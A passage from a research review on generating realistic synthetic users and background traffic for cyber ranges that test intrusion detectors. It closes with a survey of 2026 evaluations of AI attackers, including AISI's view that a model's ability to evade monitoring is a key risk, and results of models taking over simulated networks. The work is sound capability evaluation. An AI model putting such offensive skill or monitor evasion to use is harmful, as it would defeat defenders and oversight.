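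### Personas, friends and beliefs

The 2018 version already kept a record of what each character knew, what it could realistically know, and how much of the exercise had passed. The SEI has since added a server called Pandora, which generates a suitable web page or document when a client requests one, and another server that imitates a social media site, according to Carnegie Mellon University's description of version 8. Version 8 also added random delays to timelines, which removes one telltale pattern, pauses that always last exactly ten seconds.

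CMU SEI's *GHOSTS NPC Framework* describes version 9 of the framework, in which a persona generator gives each character a name, a career, a social network and beliefs. The beliefs change as characters interact, and operators can watch this on a dashboard. Language models can generate conversation and documents. The SEI says that organisations use the core system in real exercises, but that individual handlers and some newer features are still changing.

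These additions should make the content more varied. They may have less effect on the order of events, because the overview does not explain how a belief would change which program a character opens next. Written timelines also remain common elsewhere. In *ACTING*, the 2026 design for linked cyber ranges, organisers define each user's actions and their timing before the exercise starts.

### D2U: learning the order from a real person

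Anyone who writes a timeline by hand has to guess how people divide up their day, but researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, recorded it. *D2U* (2021), by Oesch, Bridges and colleagues, describes a script that noted every half second which application was at the front of a person's screen. Eight hours of recording gives 57,600 observations, but they don't include what the person read, typed or clicked.

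The researchers reduced the data to one observation every five seconds and grouped rarely used applications into one category. When the script had been off for a long time, they filled the gap with copies of the person's activity from before and after it.

Boothe-Rabek arguably trained a generative model on data from users' own computers in 2003, with WinNTGen's browsing model. D2U, which later claimed to be the first to do this, added the whole working day across all applications.

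Oesch and colleagues tried three types of model. In a Markov chain, the next application depends on the last one or two. A hidden Markov model adds a few unobserved states, each with its own mix of applications; one state might correspond to writing and another to answering messages. The third type, the random surfer, comes from PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages. With probability *π* the user follows a habit that depends on the current application, and otherwise jumps to one chosen without regard to it:

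probability of going from *i* to *j* = *π* × *T*(*i*, *j*) + (1 − *π*) × *p*(*j*)

Here *T*(*i*, *j*) is how often the user goes from application *i* to application *j* out of habit, and *p*(*j*) is how often a new task starts with *j*.

The type of model turned out to matter less than how it handled time. Suppose a model chooses again every five seconds, and the chance of staying in the same application is *q* each time. Then:

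probability of staying for at least *k* more steps = *q*^*k*

If *q* is 0.9, the chance of staying in the same application for another ten minutes, or 120 steps, is about three in a million. Real people make many quick switches but also work in one application for a long time, and a single value of *q* cannot produce both. Boothe-Rabek had the same problem with waiting times. D2U's better models first choose the next application, then draw the time spent in it from the durations recorded for that application.

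The other improvement was to account for the time of day. The researchers grouped the hours in a person's recordings by their mix of applications and trained a separate model for each group. To generate a day, the software picks a group for each hour based on the time and the groups it picked for the previous two hours. That group's model then generates the activity for the hour.

With different settings, this made 24 versions. Oesch and colleagues show results for one person, with 42 days of usable data collected over about two months. They compared the versions with the real days by eye, using charts with a colour for each application, and did not score the similarity numerically. Versions that chose again every five seconds switched programs far too often. Versions that ignored the time of day had the user working early and late but logged out for long stretches around midday, neither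 of which happened in the real data. The best versions combined both improvements with either a Markov chain based on the previous two applications or a hidden Markov model with five or seven states.

Even with both improvements, the random surfer changed programs too often. This may be partly because the researchers had set it up to favour an even split between habits and jumps.

They acknowledged that firmer conclusions would need data from many more users. In an ORNL announcement, Oesch says that D2U can create unlimited, realistic test users. The models can generate any number of new days, but the published evidence of realism is a set of charts for one person, and it covers only which program was in the foreground. D2U's model can have a user working in the browser at 10:15, but other settings have to determine which page opens, and nothing links that page to the document the user was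 just editing.

How much the synthetic users vary depends on how many people Oak Ridge records. If 50 synthetic users share one person's model, they will have the same favourite programs and the same lunch hour, and a detector that compares users with their colleagues could learn from this similarity.

### Did Oak Ridge test detectors against emulated users?

*Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* describes two contests for commercial security tools, only one of which used synthetic users. The first contest, which had none, tested endpoint protection on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Each virtual machine existed for less than five minutes. It started up, downloaded one file, gave the tool time to inspect it, ran the file if the tool had not yet classified it, and sent off the result.

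The second contest tested network detectors and did use emulated users, on about 400 machines. These users logged in and out, exchanged mail, visited common websites and used servers. Oak Ridge describes the software as a data-driven user emulation system but doesn't name it. It was probably D2U or a closely related system, since Bridges worked on both projects and the D2U researchers reported running more than 300 emulated users on a range that tests defensive tools.

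Most of the background traffic in this contest was real, however. Oak Ridge combined the 400 machines' traffic with real network traffic averaging 1.25 gigabits a second, and in some tests with four times as much. The emulated users only had to keep the machines under attack from standing out, and Oak Ridge scattered the machines' addresses among the real ones for the same reason. Mixing in real traffic avoids the shortage of variety that Mahoney and Chan found in the 1999 data. Like their mixtures, it would not work against a detector that learns each machine's habits separately.

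The detectors in the second contest received only packets, with no logs from the machines, so the contest provides no evidence that the emulated users' activity would look normal to software running on those machines.

### DASH: goals and mistakes

Timelines and D2U's models both produce actions without modelling the user's reasons for them. *Unbelievable Agents for Large Scale Security Simulation* (Lin, Blythe and colleagues, 2010), from the Information Sciences Institute at the University of Southern California, describes a design that starts from those reasons. Lin and colleagues called their agents "unbelievable" because the agents did not have to convince anyone in conversation, only behave like people in the ways that affect security.

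*Testing Cyber Security with Simulated Humans* (Blythe, Botello and colleagues, 2011) presents a first version of a user model that represents the user's beliefs, desires and intentions, a standard scheme in artificial intelligence. On each cycle, the program picks one of the user's current tasks. It either breaks the task into smaller ones or carries out a single action, such as opening a browser, and then checks what has changed.

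One of their synthetic workers, for example, has to fill in a cell of a shared spreadsheet with information from a website. The program opens Windows software, visits the site, enters the value and tells the worker's manager. If the site is down, the plan fails, and the program searches its library for another plan with the same goal, such as using a second website. The worker later checks the cell. If the value has changed, the worker calls IT support and stops work until someone from IT has logged in and declared the problem fixed.

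Each user has a fatigue value that rises towards a maximum during work, at a rate that depends on the user and the task. The program uses this value to calculate the chance of an error in most tasks, so a user is more likely to enter something incorrectly late in a long session. When fatigue passes a threshold, the user takes a break, perhaps to browse for fun, and the value falls. Lin and colleagues had also planned to model stress, which would rise when something blocked a user's goal or the computer seemed compromised. A stressed user might ignore a warning or turn off security software to save time.

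In one experiment, Blythe and colleagues disabled half of the websites that the workers needed. The team filled an average of 6 cells out of 10 when each cell had only one possible source, and 9.5 when each had three. Chance alone would leave at least one working source for about 5 cells in the first case and 9 in the second, so the result mostly reflects the number of spare websites. Still, the workers made use of the spares, which a fixed script that names a single website could not do.

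The second experiment is more interesting as a way to generate traffic. An attack corrupts the spreadsheet, and all the workers call the same IT specialist. When the specialist never needs a break, the team's traffic rises steadily until the work is done. With a break every 40 time steps, calls pile up, the workers sit idle, and traffic comes in bursts as the backlog clears. With a break every 10 steps, the backlog never clears. The bursts result from seven simple users depending on one another, and no one programmed them directly. The paper gives the lengths of the breaks only as "X" and "Y", so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly from its description.

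DASH, short for DeterLab Agents Simulating Humans, grew out of this work. *Human User Emulation using DASH*, a help page from the public security testbed DeterLab, describes a rational module that makes plans and predicts their results from the user's mental model of how a system works, and an instinctive module that handles unconscious reactions. In *FARM*, Blythe lists attention, fatigue, stress and mood among the factors that can change a user's response.

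The mental models also allow consistent errors. A user who misunderstands how a system works will make the same mistake every time, even when well rested, whereas a tired user slips at random. Researchers have used DASH to model how people manage passwords for several accounts and how operators make decisions in a power plant.

Real people also vary in how they do the same job. Lin and colleagues point out that if only a third of real users work with a vulnerable feature of a program, a test in which all or none of the synthetic users use it will give the wrong result for an attack on that feature. They also mention that the designers of the video game Halo reduced the variety of their computer-controlled characters because players found them less believable when they differed too much.

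The main drawback of DASH is the labour it requires. DeterLab warns that programming users' behaviour can take a long time, and offers a library of ready-made users to reduce the work. The 2011 users also could not read the emails they received. When one user emailed another, a real message crossed the test network, and a second network carried its meaning in a form the program could process. The recipient could use the meaning only after the real email had arrived, so the timing was right, but an intruder who opened the mailbox would not have found a real conversation.

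Blythe and colleagues based the effects of fatigue on published research but did not compare their simulated teams with real office workers. *PHASE* similarly criticises two other simulators, CybORG and Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, for assuming human-like behaviour without validation against real data.

### Chimera: employees who can read their email

*Simulation réaliste d'utilisateurs pour les systèmes d'information en Cyber Range* (Dey, Costé and colleagues, 2021) used text-generating models to write conversations and documents for synthetic users, but still relied partly on fixed rules to operate each workstation. *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models control of each synthetic user's whole working day, to produce data for detecting insider threats, which are attacks by employees or by people using an employee's account.

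Each synthetic employee consists of two language-model agents. One plans the work and assigns tasks, and the other carries them out with a terminal, a browser and file-handling tools. Each employee has a written profile. For example, one is a 38-year-old lead programmer who is organised and calm, likes strategy board games and tends to work until about eight in the evening.

Every morning the planning agent writes a schedule. The employee then attends meetings, searches the web, writes documents or code and emails colleagues. The agent revises the rest of the schedule after each conversation, so an urgent request from a colleague at eleven can change the employee's afternoon. Some employees are also attackers, and the software fits the attack into their schedules alongside their normal work.

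Yu and colleagues simulated a month of work at each of three 20-employee organisations: a company making a shooting game, a financial firm designing an investment fund, and a medical institution compiling patient records and studying influenza. The simulations included 15 kinds of insider attack, three of which combined several methods and came from real court cases or investigations. Every employee worked in a container, a lightweight, isolated Linux-style environment, rather than on a full Windows desktop.

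The resulting dataset has about 2 billion records of logins, emails, web visits and file operations, 4.5 billion network packets and 18.2 billion system log entries. Yu and colleagues count 0.2 billion logins. Even if all three organisations ran for a month with each of the study's three language models, that would be about 37,000 logins per employee per day, so the figure either counts something other than people logging in or is wrong.

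Five security experts each rated the realism of 100 entries from Chimera and 100 from each of two older datasets, on a scale from 1 to 5. Chimera averaged 4.20. TWOS, a recording of students in a five-day security competition, averaged 4.25, and CERT, a widely used synthetic dataset, averaged only 1.78. The experts agreed closely with one another.

This is good evidence that the individual entries look plausible. But the experts did not review an employee's activity over a week, and they rated no packets or system logs, which make up more than 90% of the dataset. TWOS is also a weak stand-in for an office, because its students were active around the clock and privacy rules had forced its makers to mask parts of the students' messages. CERT's low score is due in large part to its text, which is mostly meaningless combinations of words.

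Yu and colleagues then trained four detectors to classify each employee's day as malicious or benign. The table gives each detector's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alerts that were real and is 1 for a perfect detector.

| Detector | Game company | Finance | Medical | CERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| CNN | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
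| GCN | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| DS-IID | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The averages are 0.76 for Chimera and 0.93 for CERT. The paper's summary instead reports 0.83 and 0.99, but the gap is about the same, so Chimera is harder for these detectors either way. Its harmless employees may behave more like real ones, whose work is varied and sometimes looks suspicious, or its employees may behave erratically in ways that real employees would not. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

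Detectors trained on one organisation often did badly on another. Yu and colleagues trained the SVM detector on the medical institution, where it scored 0.72 in testing, but it scored only 0.28 on the financial firm. It had apparently learned mostly patterns specific to one synthetic workplace rather than general signs of insider attacks.

Three of the detectors, when trained on CERT, flagged every day in the Chimera data as malicious. They were right 30% of the time, so 30% of the days in those tests must have been malicious. At that rate, a detector might catch 80% of attacks, with 80% of its alerts being real. By the base-rate formula, fewer than 1% of the same detector's alerts would be real if one day in a thousand were malicious.

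### The language model's own habits

Yu and colleagues also ran the game company with three different language models and the same instructions. The table gives their averages.

| Model | Start of day | End of day | Events | Messages between employees | Failed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 7:41 | 19:48 | 6,627 | 2,829 | 985 |
| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6:58 | 19:01 | 4,522 | 349 | 1,017 |
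| DeepSeek V3 | 7:43 | 22:47 | 4,735 | 390 | 872 |

Messages make up 43% of the events with GPT-4o but only about 8% with the other two models. An anomaly detector trained on one version of this company would probably rate the others as highly anomalous, even though the staff, their jobs and their project are the same.

The synthetic employees that ran on DeepSeek often worked late, sometimes until midnight, because the agents kept revising the same documents and could not agree that the work was finished. With Gemini, 22.5% of simple tasks failed at the first attempt, usually because the model used a tool incorrectly or called one that did not exist. All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. Newer models will presumably show other patterns of behavior, and all the synthetic employees that run on the same model will share them.

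The writing may be recognisable too. In Yu and colleagues' example of a good email, an engineer at the financial firm lists potential roadblocks under a heading, with a mitigation for each. The email makes far more sense than CERT's random text, but an office where everybody writes like this would be unusual, and software that examines the contents of mail could learn to recognise the style.

### Running the same day twice, and paying for it

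A GHOSTS timeline with exact actions is the easiest to repeat, because the same file gives the same instructions each time. D2U is nearly as easy to repeat because its models write their choices into a configuration file before the day begins, so a laboratory can generate one varied day and run it against every detector. As with WinNTGen's replays, these users cannot react to the intruder or the detector.

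DASH's users can react, which makes their behavior harder to repeat. Uetz and colleagues, whose own synthetic users use a fixed random seed, suggest DASH as a more sophisticated replacement but warn that it may be less deterministic. Language models make runs even harder to repeat. If one synthetic employee words an email differently in the second run, the recipient may change its schedule for the afternoon, and so may everyone the recipient talks to. A laboratory that relies on a commercial model also cannot repeat the test after the provider withdraws the model.

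Running real applications for each synthetic user takes a lot of memory. In *GHOSTS v8.0 Implementation*, Bennouna (2025) gives each Windows client at least two processor cores, 8 gigabytes of memory and 40 gigabytes of storage, so 100 users would need 800 gigabytes of memory. At Oak Ridge, a server with 384 gigabytes of memory comfortably ran 50 Windows machines, but running more caused problems. The SEI's "Lite" client can run hundreds of synthetic users on one computer because it sends network traffic without opening real applications. This saves money but loses most of the traces that real applications would leave on the computer.

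Chimera's containers need less memory than Windows desktops, but its simulated employees use a language model for every plan, conversation and task. Yu and colleagues limited the simulation to a month partly because of the cost, though they do not give a price per employee. They also reached the model providers' request limits.

Installing synthetic users can also change the network. To control several GHOSTS machines from one server, Bennouna turned off real-time protection in Windows Defender, stored each user's password so that the machine would log in automatically, and allowed file sharing without a password. This was a small demonstration, and GHOSTS does not require all of these changes. They would matter a great deal in a test of stealth, because an intruder would face weaker defences than in a normal office and one of the main means of detecting the intruder would be switched off.

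*PicoDomain* (2020) describes a small public dataset that partly avoids such traces. Its makers used two scripts for web browsing and file sharing, but logged in, logged out and restarted the machines by hand, through the software that ran the virtual machines. Logging in by hand is practical for a few machines, but not for the hundreds that GHOSTS and D2U are meant to run.

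## How can one tell whether synthetic activity is realistic enough?

Synthetic activity can be realistic enough for one detector and useless for another. In *LegoTG*, Mirkovic and Bartlett used a traffic-generation framework from the University of Southern California to reproduce a minute of traffic from a link between Japan and the United States. The volume from second to second was nearly identical to the original, but the recording had cut packets short, so their software filled the gaps with padding. The padding would hardly affect a device that measures bits per second. However, a signature system would be searching padding for attacks, and a detector that learns when each employee logs in would have no logins to learn from.

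A laboratory has to decide what its detector examines before it can check whether the synthetic activity is realistic enough. The weakest check is to compare statistics of the real and synthetic activity. A stronger one is to train a classifier to tell the two apart, and the strongest is to run the detector on both.

### Comparing the statistics

Traffic generators that learn from recordings are usually checked in the first way. Harpoon, the generator by Sommers and Barford, treats all TCP traffic as file transfers. It takes five things from a site's flow records: file sizes, the gaps between connections, how often each source address appears, how often each destination address does, and how many pairs of machines are active in each interval, typically five minutes. It draws file sizes and gaps directly from the recorded values instead of fitting a standard curve. To choose the number of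 active pairs, it simulates one pair after another until their combined traffic reaches the number of bytes recorded for that interval.

Sommers and Barford tested Harpoon on a week of flow records from the University of Wisconsin and two days of packets from the University of Auckland. Harpoon's traffic closely matched the recorded traffic in bytes and flows per interval, file sizes, and the popularity of addresses. The gaps between connections matched too, except for the shortest, where the operating system's task switching every 10 milliseconds produced visible steps in the distribution.

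These are mostly the statistics that Harpoon copies, so the agreement mainly shows that the software works. The statistics it does not copy are a harder test. When Harpoon reproduced an hour of the Auckland traffic, its packets averaged 1,106 bytes, compared with 610 in the original, because every link in the laboratory had the same maximum packet size. Harpoon also failed to match the traffic's variation over periods shorter than a round trip (the time for a packet to reach the other machine and an answer to return), which Sommers and Barford had deliberately left to the network software on the test machines. Neither problem would affect an anomaly detector that looks at hourly volume, but one that has learned normal packet sizes might flag all of Harpoon's traffic.

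Swing, a later generator, adds some structure to the conversations by grouping connections less than 30 seconds apart into one exchange, and exchanges less than 300 seconds apart into one session. For each kind of application, it records the number of sessions, exchanges and connections, the sizes of requests and responses, and the lengths of the pauses. It draws new traffic at random from these records. Tmix, a tool for the ns-2 network simulator, also describes each connection by the chunks of data that the two programs send each other.

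Swing's model assumes that only one side of a connection sends at a time, which is wrong for much media and file-sharing traffic. Tmix allows both sides to send at once, but cannot mix that with ordinary requests and responses on the same connection. Neither model represents the time a server spends preparing its answer. When Mirkovic and Bartlett ran Swing's model in LegoTG, it reproduced connections longer than a second poorly because it omits this time. Harpoon's model also did badly, with 85% of its connections shorter than a second, compared with 65% in the original traffic.

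### What the generators never see

A generator can only imitate the connections it learned from, and many connections in a real recording are too messy to use. Swing needs several measurements of the round-trip time from each machine. Harpoon needs a connection with a proper beginning and end. Mirkovic and Bartlett counted what was left of their one-minute recording after applying each requirement:

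| Traffic kept | Packets | Gigabytes | Addresses | Pairs of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 3.0 million | 2.0 | 137,600 | 145,200 |
| Connections Swing can use | 1.1 million | 0.9 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| Connections Harpoon can use | 0.46 million | 0.4 | 1,900 | 1,800 |

Swing's model starts from less than half of the recording's bytes and under 2% of its pairs. Many of the lost addresses probably belonged to scanners or to machines that got no reply. McHugh found this sort of junk traffic lacking in the 1998 data, and it matters for false alarms. A laboratory should compare Swing's output with the whole recording, because a comparison with only the connections Swing selected would not show that the junk was gone.

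Mirkovic and Bartlett's own model, TwoSew, copies each usable connection as a list of moments when one side sends data or waits for it. They achieved their close match in volume by also replaying all the remaining packets. The copied connections slow down when the network is congested, as real ones do, but the replayed packets do not.

Each computer could handle only about 500 of these send and wait events a second, so even the copied connections had errors in their durations until the researchers spread the work over more computers. Overloaded machines can therefore make background traffic unrealistic even if the model is good.

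### Can a program tell them apart?

If the laboratory compares statistics one at a time, someone has to decide which differences are large. A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, gives a single number instead. The laboratory trains it on real and synthetic examples, then measures how often it correctly identifies new ones, half of which are real.

The best possible score depends on the total variation distance *D* between the two kinds of activity. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of seeing *x* in real activity and *q*(*x*) is its probability in synthetic activity, then:

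*D* = ½ Σₓ |*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)|

*D* is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The best strategy is to guess whichever source makes *x* more likely. On a balanced sample, this gives:

best accuracy = ½ Σₓ max(*p*(*x*), *q*(*x*)) = ½ + *D*/2

The second step works because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, and each set of probabilities sums to 1.

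In Harpoon's case, 65% of real connections and 85% of synthetic ones lasted less than a second. If the classifier knows only whether a connection was that short, *D* = ½ × (0.20 + 0.20) = 0.20, and the best accuracy is 60%. The classifier reaches this by calling every short connection synthetic and every long one real, which correctly labels 85% of the synthetic connections and 35% of the real ones, for an average of 60%.

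That seems a fairly good imitation of a single connection, since guessing would score 50%, but few detectors judge a network by one connection. Given 100 independent connections from the same source, the classifier can count the short ones, label the source synthetic if there are 76 or more, and be right about 99% of the time. Real connections come in clusters, so it might need more than 100, but a small difference in single events can still become obvious over a day.

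### Why a failed classifier proves little

A score near 50% can mean that the classifier was poor or had too few examples. Even a perfect classifier can use only the features it receives. Discarding information never increases the distance between two distributions, so the overall distance is at least as large as the distance measured on a few features.

The missing information may just be how features go together. For example, half of an office's logins might be accountants opening the finance server by day and the other half technicians opening the backup server by night, while the synthetic users choose the time and the server independently, with even odds. A classifier given only the time or only the server has 50% accuracy at telling real logins from synthetic ones. With both features, the real logins fall into two combinations with probability 0.5 each, while the synthetic ones fall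 into four with probability 0.25 each, so *D* is 0.5 and the best accuracy is 75%. A detector that flags accountants who work at night would raise alerts constantly in the synthetic office.

The 1999 traffic is a real example of the same problem. Its volume in each 15-minute period resembled a real base's, and a classifier given only those volumes might have failed to distinguish the two, but Mahoney and Chan could tell them apart just by counting the outside addresses.

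A high score is stronger evidence, because no classifier can beat the limit except by luck. An accuracy of 60% on a large set of new examples means that *D* is at least about 0.2. But the difference may not matter, since the classifier may be using a control message that the detector does not use. Two real offices would also be easy to tell apart, if only by their server names. A fairer comparison is with how well the same classifier separates two real networks of the same kind, or two months of one network.

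A classifier score that most people would consider a success may still not be good enough for intrusion detection, where false alarms have to be extremely rare. *D* limits how far a detector's false-alarm rate can differ between real and synthetic events, as long as the detector judges the same units as the classifier. If the best classifier scores 50.5%, *D* is 0.01. A detector that meets Axelsson's target of one false alarm per 100,000 events on synthetic data could then have a rate of just over 1% on real data, about a thousand times higher. On a network with a million events a day, that would mean about 10,000 false alarms instead of 10.

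A classifier alone could rule this out only if *D* were around 0.00001, which would make the best possible accuracy 50.0005%. Distinguishing that from chance would take more than ten billion test events.

### Running the detector on both

Measuring the false alarms directly takes far less data. At one false alarm per 100,000 events, ten million harmless events produce about 100 false alarms, give or take 10 by chance. That is enough to show whether the rate doubles on real activity. Someone has to check the alerts from the real network, because some may be real attacks.

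An anomaly detector needs more care, because it learns from the background activity as well as raising alerts on it. One can train and test the detector on real activity, do the same with synthetic activity, and compare the results. One can also train it on synthetic activity and run it on the real network, which is closer to what a customer would experience after buying a product that did well on a cyber range. Chimera's detectors did badly when moved from one synthetic company to another, so one can't assume that a detector trained on synthetic activity will work at a real company.

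The attacks also have to be the same on both backgrounds. That is hard to arrange on a working network, but mixtures like Mahoney and Chan's keep the attacks and change only the background. The drop in each detector's score then shows how much the detector depended on the old background, which a statistical comparison could not show.

Passing this test is evidence of realism only for the detector used. A signature system may raise the same alerts on two backgrounds even when an anomaly detector raises completely different ones. The totals can also match by accident, for example if synthetic users cause false alarms by logging in at odd hours and real users cause just as many by installing software. The reasons for the alerts are therefore worth comparing as well as their number.

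### How much can the choice of background change a result?

Most published experiments on this question test network equipment and measuring tools, not intrusion detectors. They still show that two sets of background traffic can match on an obvious statistic but produce different test results.

Sommers and Barford tested a router with traffic from two generators, Harpoon and a commercial one that spaces its packets evenly, at the same average load. At about 600 megabits a second, the router forwarded almost exactly as much traffic from each. At about 900, it dropped some of Harpoon's packets but none of the evenly spaced ones, because Harpoon's traffic came in bursts. A test using only evenly spaced packets would have overestimated how much traffic the router could handle without loss.

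In *Evaluating Distributed Systems*, Vishwanath and Vahdat asked whether background traffic matters in tests of network services. In one experiment they compared pathload and pathchirp, two tools that estimate a link's spare capacity. Both tools became less accurate as the traffic grew burstier and more realistic.

Bartlett and Mirkovic repeated part of that experiment and extended it in *Expressing Different Traffic Models Using The LegoTG Framework*. Ten machines sent background traffic across a shared link while one of the tools tried to measure the remaining capacity. The researchers recorded the traffic on the link to find the true value, and ran each combination five times. One background was a constant stream of packets, and the others all came from the same minute of the Japan–US recording. To make the link busier, they reduced its capacity instead of adding traffic, since extra connections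 might have distorted the models.

The results below are for a link that is 70% full, with rates in megabits a second.

| Background | Average rate | Link capacity | Effect on the tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant stream | 150 | 214 | More accurate than with Swing's model |
| Swing's model | 165 | 235 | Both less accurate |
| TwoSew | 191 | 272 | Both slightly less accurate again |
| TwoSew plus replay of the other packets | 385 | 550 | Pathload overestimates much less than with Swing or TwoSew |

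In the earlier rows, more realistic traffic made both tools perform worse. Surprisingly, pathload improved in the last row, which added the rest of the recording, mostly UDP packets that do not slow down for congestion. Bartlett and Mirkovic concluded that models of the same recording can lead to drastically different results.

Some of pathload's improvement may have come from a faster link, however. Keeping the link 70% full with the last background required a much faster one, which left 165 megabits a second of spare capacity instead of 70 or 81. Unlike Vishwanath and Vahdat, Bartlett and Mirkovic did not see pathchirp overestimate capacity. They suggested that shorter trials or different network cards might explain the difference.

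Tests of intrusion detectors should use several backgrounds that differ in ways the designers are unsure about. If a detector's ranking changes when the synthetic users keep different hours or write more email, it depends partly on those choices. If the ranking stays the same, the test is more convincing, though the backgrounds may all share a flaw.

### The 2009 DARPA dataset

Ten years after the second Lincoln Laboratory evaluation, another DARPA programme produced a much larger synthetic dataset. It covers 3 to 12 November 2009 and takes up about 6.4 terabytes, according to *DARPA Scalable Network Monitoring-20091103* (2009), a description from LANDER, the project that distributes it. The dataset imitates traffic between the internet and a network with room for 65,536 addresses. The background consists of web, mail and DNS traffic, and the attacks include worms and floods.

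The main assessment of the DARPA 2009 dataset is *DARPA-2009 Intrusion Detection Dataset Report* (2014), by Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos of Colorado State University. They had no information about how the traffic had been made and worked out the layout of the network from the packets. They knew about the artifacts in the 1999 data but left checking the new data for them to future work. They also did not compare the new data with real traffic, so their report cannot show which features of the dataset match those of real traffic.

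Their counts do allow some rough checks. Nearly 18,000 outside addresses completed at least one connection, so the new data seems to avoid the worst shortage in the 1999 data, where only 29 outside addresses opened connections to the base. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the new one also includes servers that local users visited.

Other counts look less natural, because the traffic doesn't drop at weekends. The network carried 845 million TCP packets on Saturday and 843 million on Sunday, compared with 839 million to 854 million on full weekdays. An office would normally be much quieter on a Sunday, and the Los Alamos records show such a weekly rhythm. A detector that relies on weekly patterns would wrongly learn from this data that weekends are as busy as weekdays.

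About 3.25 billion packets went to the standard port for unencrypted web traffic, and only 12,274 went to the standard port for encrypted web traffic. Thousands of real users would surely have sent more encrypted traffic, because even in 2009 people used encryption to log in to banks and webmail.

The DNS traffic is also odd. The network's name server sent between 1.49 and 1.50 million packets to each of 13 addresses belonging to the internet's root name servers. A real name server caches most of the root servers' answers and tends to send more queries to the servers that respond fastest. The even split is probably a simulation artifact.

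The attacks occur on every day of the recording, so anomaly detectors have no clean period for training, which the 1999 data did provide. Gharaibeh and Papadopoulos also found an address in the list of attacks that never appears in the traffic. They still expected the data to remain useful, especially for anomaly detectors, which do not need examples of the latest attacks. But anomaly detectors depend more than other detectors on the background traffic, and this evidence does not show how well they would perform on real traffic.

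### Finding something real to compare with

All of these tests need records of real activity as a reference, but privacy concerns make such records scarce. Those concerns are also usually why a laboratory generated synthetic activity. Published flow records can be used to compare traffic volumes, but not emails or documents.

An organisation could run the comparison on its own premises and publish only the classifier's accuracy and the number of alerts, so it would not have to release any recordings. However, outsiders would have to trust those numbers and could not try classifier features that the organisation had not thought of.

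A reference also describes only one place. Many connections in the Auckland recording had round trips of about 200 milliseconds, roughly the time to North America and back. A generator that reproduced those delays perfectly would be wrong for an office in Wisconsin whose servers are in the same building. Differences between people's jobs are harder to measure than distance, and probably matter more for a detector that monitors users. A model that matches one company's programmers may not match its accountants, let alone the staff of a hospital.

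The recordings used for comparison also become outdated. Harpoon's were from 2001 and 2002, and a generator that still matched them would imitate a network from before most websites used encryption. New software, a move to cloud services or a change in working hours can make activity that was normal last year unusual now. A laboratory therefore needs recent recordings from the kind of network it wants to imitate, and has to repeat the comparison when that network changes.

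## What users, traffic and defenders do current tests of AI intruders contain?

In 2026, designers of tests for AI intruders added security software, decoys and AI defenders to their networks. But the descriptions of the five tests compared below mention no synthetic users or harmless background traffic.

Two of the tests come from AISI. The Last Ones, the subject of AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, simulates an attack on a small company, and Zero Energy is a much harder successor. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, present eight networks built at Fudan University in China. In the other two tests, an AI attacker faces an AI defender. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared networks with and without such a defender. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, then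 ran 20 contests on two of the same networks. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is a skilled and patient group of attackers, often working for a state.)

In the table, "not mentioned" means that the description of the set-up contains no information on that item. The entries for Zero Energy are based on Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, which summarises AISI's technical report.

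| Test | Synthetic users | Background traffic | Detection software | Responding defender | Penalty for alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | None | None | None |
| Zero Energy | No real users; synthetic ones not mentioned | Not mentioned | Automated endpoint protection | None | Not mentioned |
| AgentCyberRange | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Honeypots, anti-virus and similar defences in some networks | An AI model, in selected networks | None in the score, but the defender may react |
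| Dynamic Cyber Ranges | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Central monitoring of computers and logs | An AI model, in the defended runs | None in the score, but the defender may react |
| Synthetic APTs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Central monitoring of computers and logs | An AI model, in every run | None in the outcome; time to detection recorded separately |

A network may have had some background traffic even if the paper doesn't mention any. Real operating systems produce some on their own, and a laboratory might run a few scripts without thinking them worth mentioning. But a team that made the effort to install a tool like GHOSTS would probably have said so, especially if it was promoting its test as realistic.

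### Starting after the break-in

AISI knew early on that its tests should cover detection. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the institute's plans, Ghanem (2025) criticised the capture-the-flag challenges that most evaluations then used, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden on a vulnerable server. These challenges rarely include good defensive monitoring. Ghanem said that a model's ability to evade monitoring systems was probably the first thing to check when evaluating the risks. A range would therefore need realistic defensive tools so that AISI could see whether the model set them off.

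According to the talk, AISI left users out of its ranges partly because the attacker was assumed to have network access already, so no employee had to open a malicious attachment. Its cyber team had also cut back on studies of targeted phishing because it thought the danger was already well evidenced. A test of detection would still need synthetic users to generate harmless activity.

Ghanem did want some of the clutter that employees leave behind, such as a document in one part of the network that reveals the layout of another part. Software that assembles a range from ready-made pieces struggles to link the parts in this way, so somebody has to design the network as a whole. Such documents give an intruder some evidence of office life, but files that nobody opens create no extra alerts for defenders.

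The Last Ones has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The later version also solved Cooling Tower, AISI's range for industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts.

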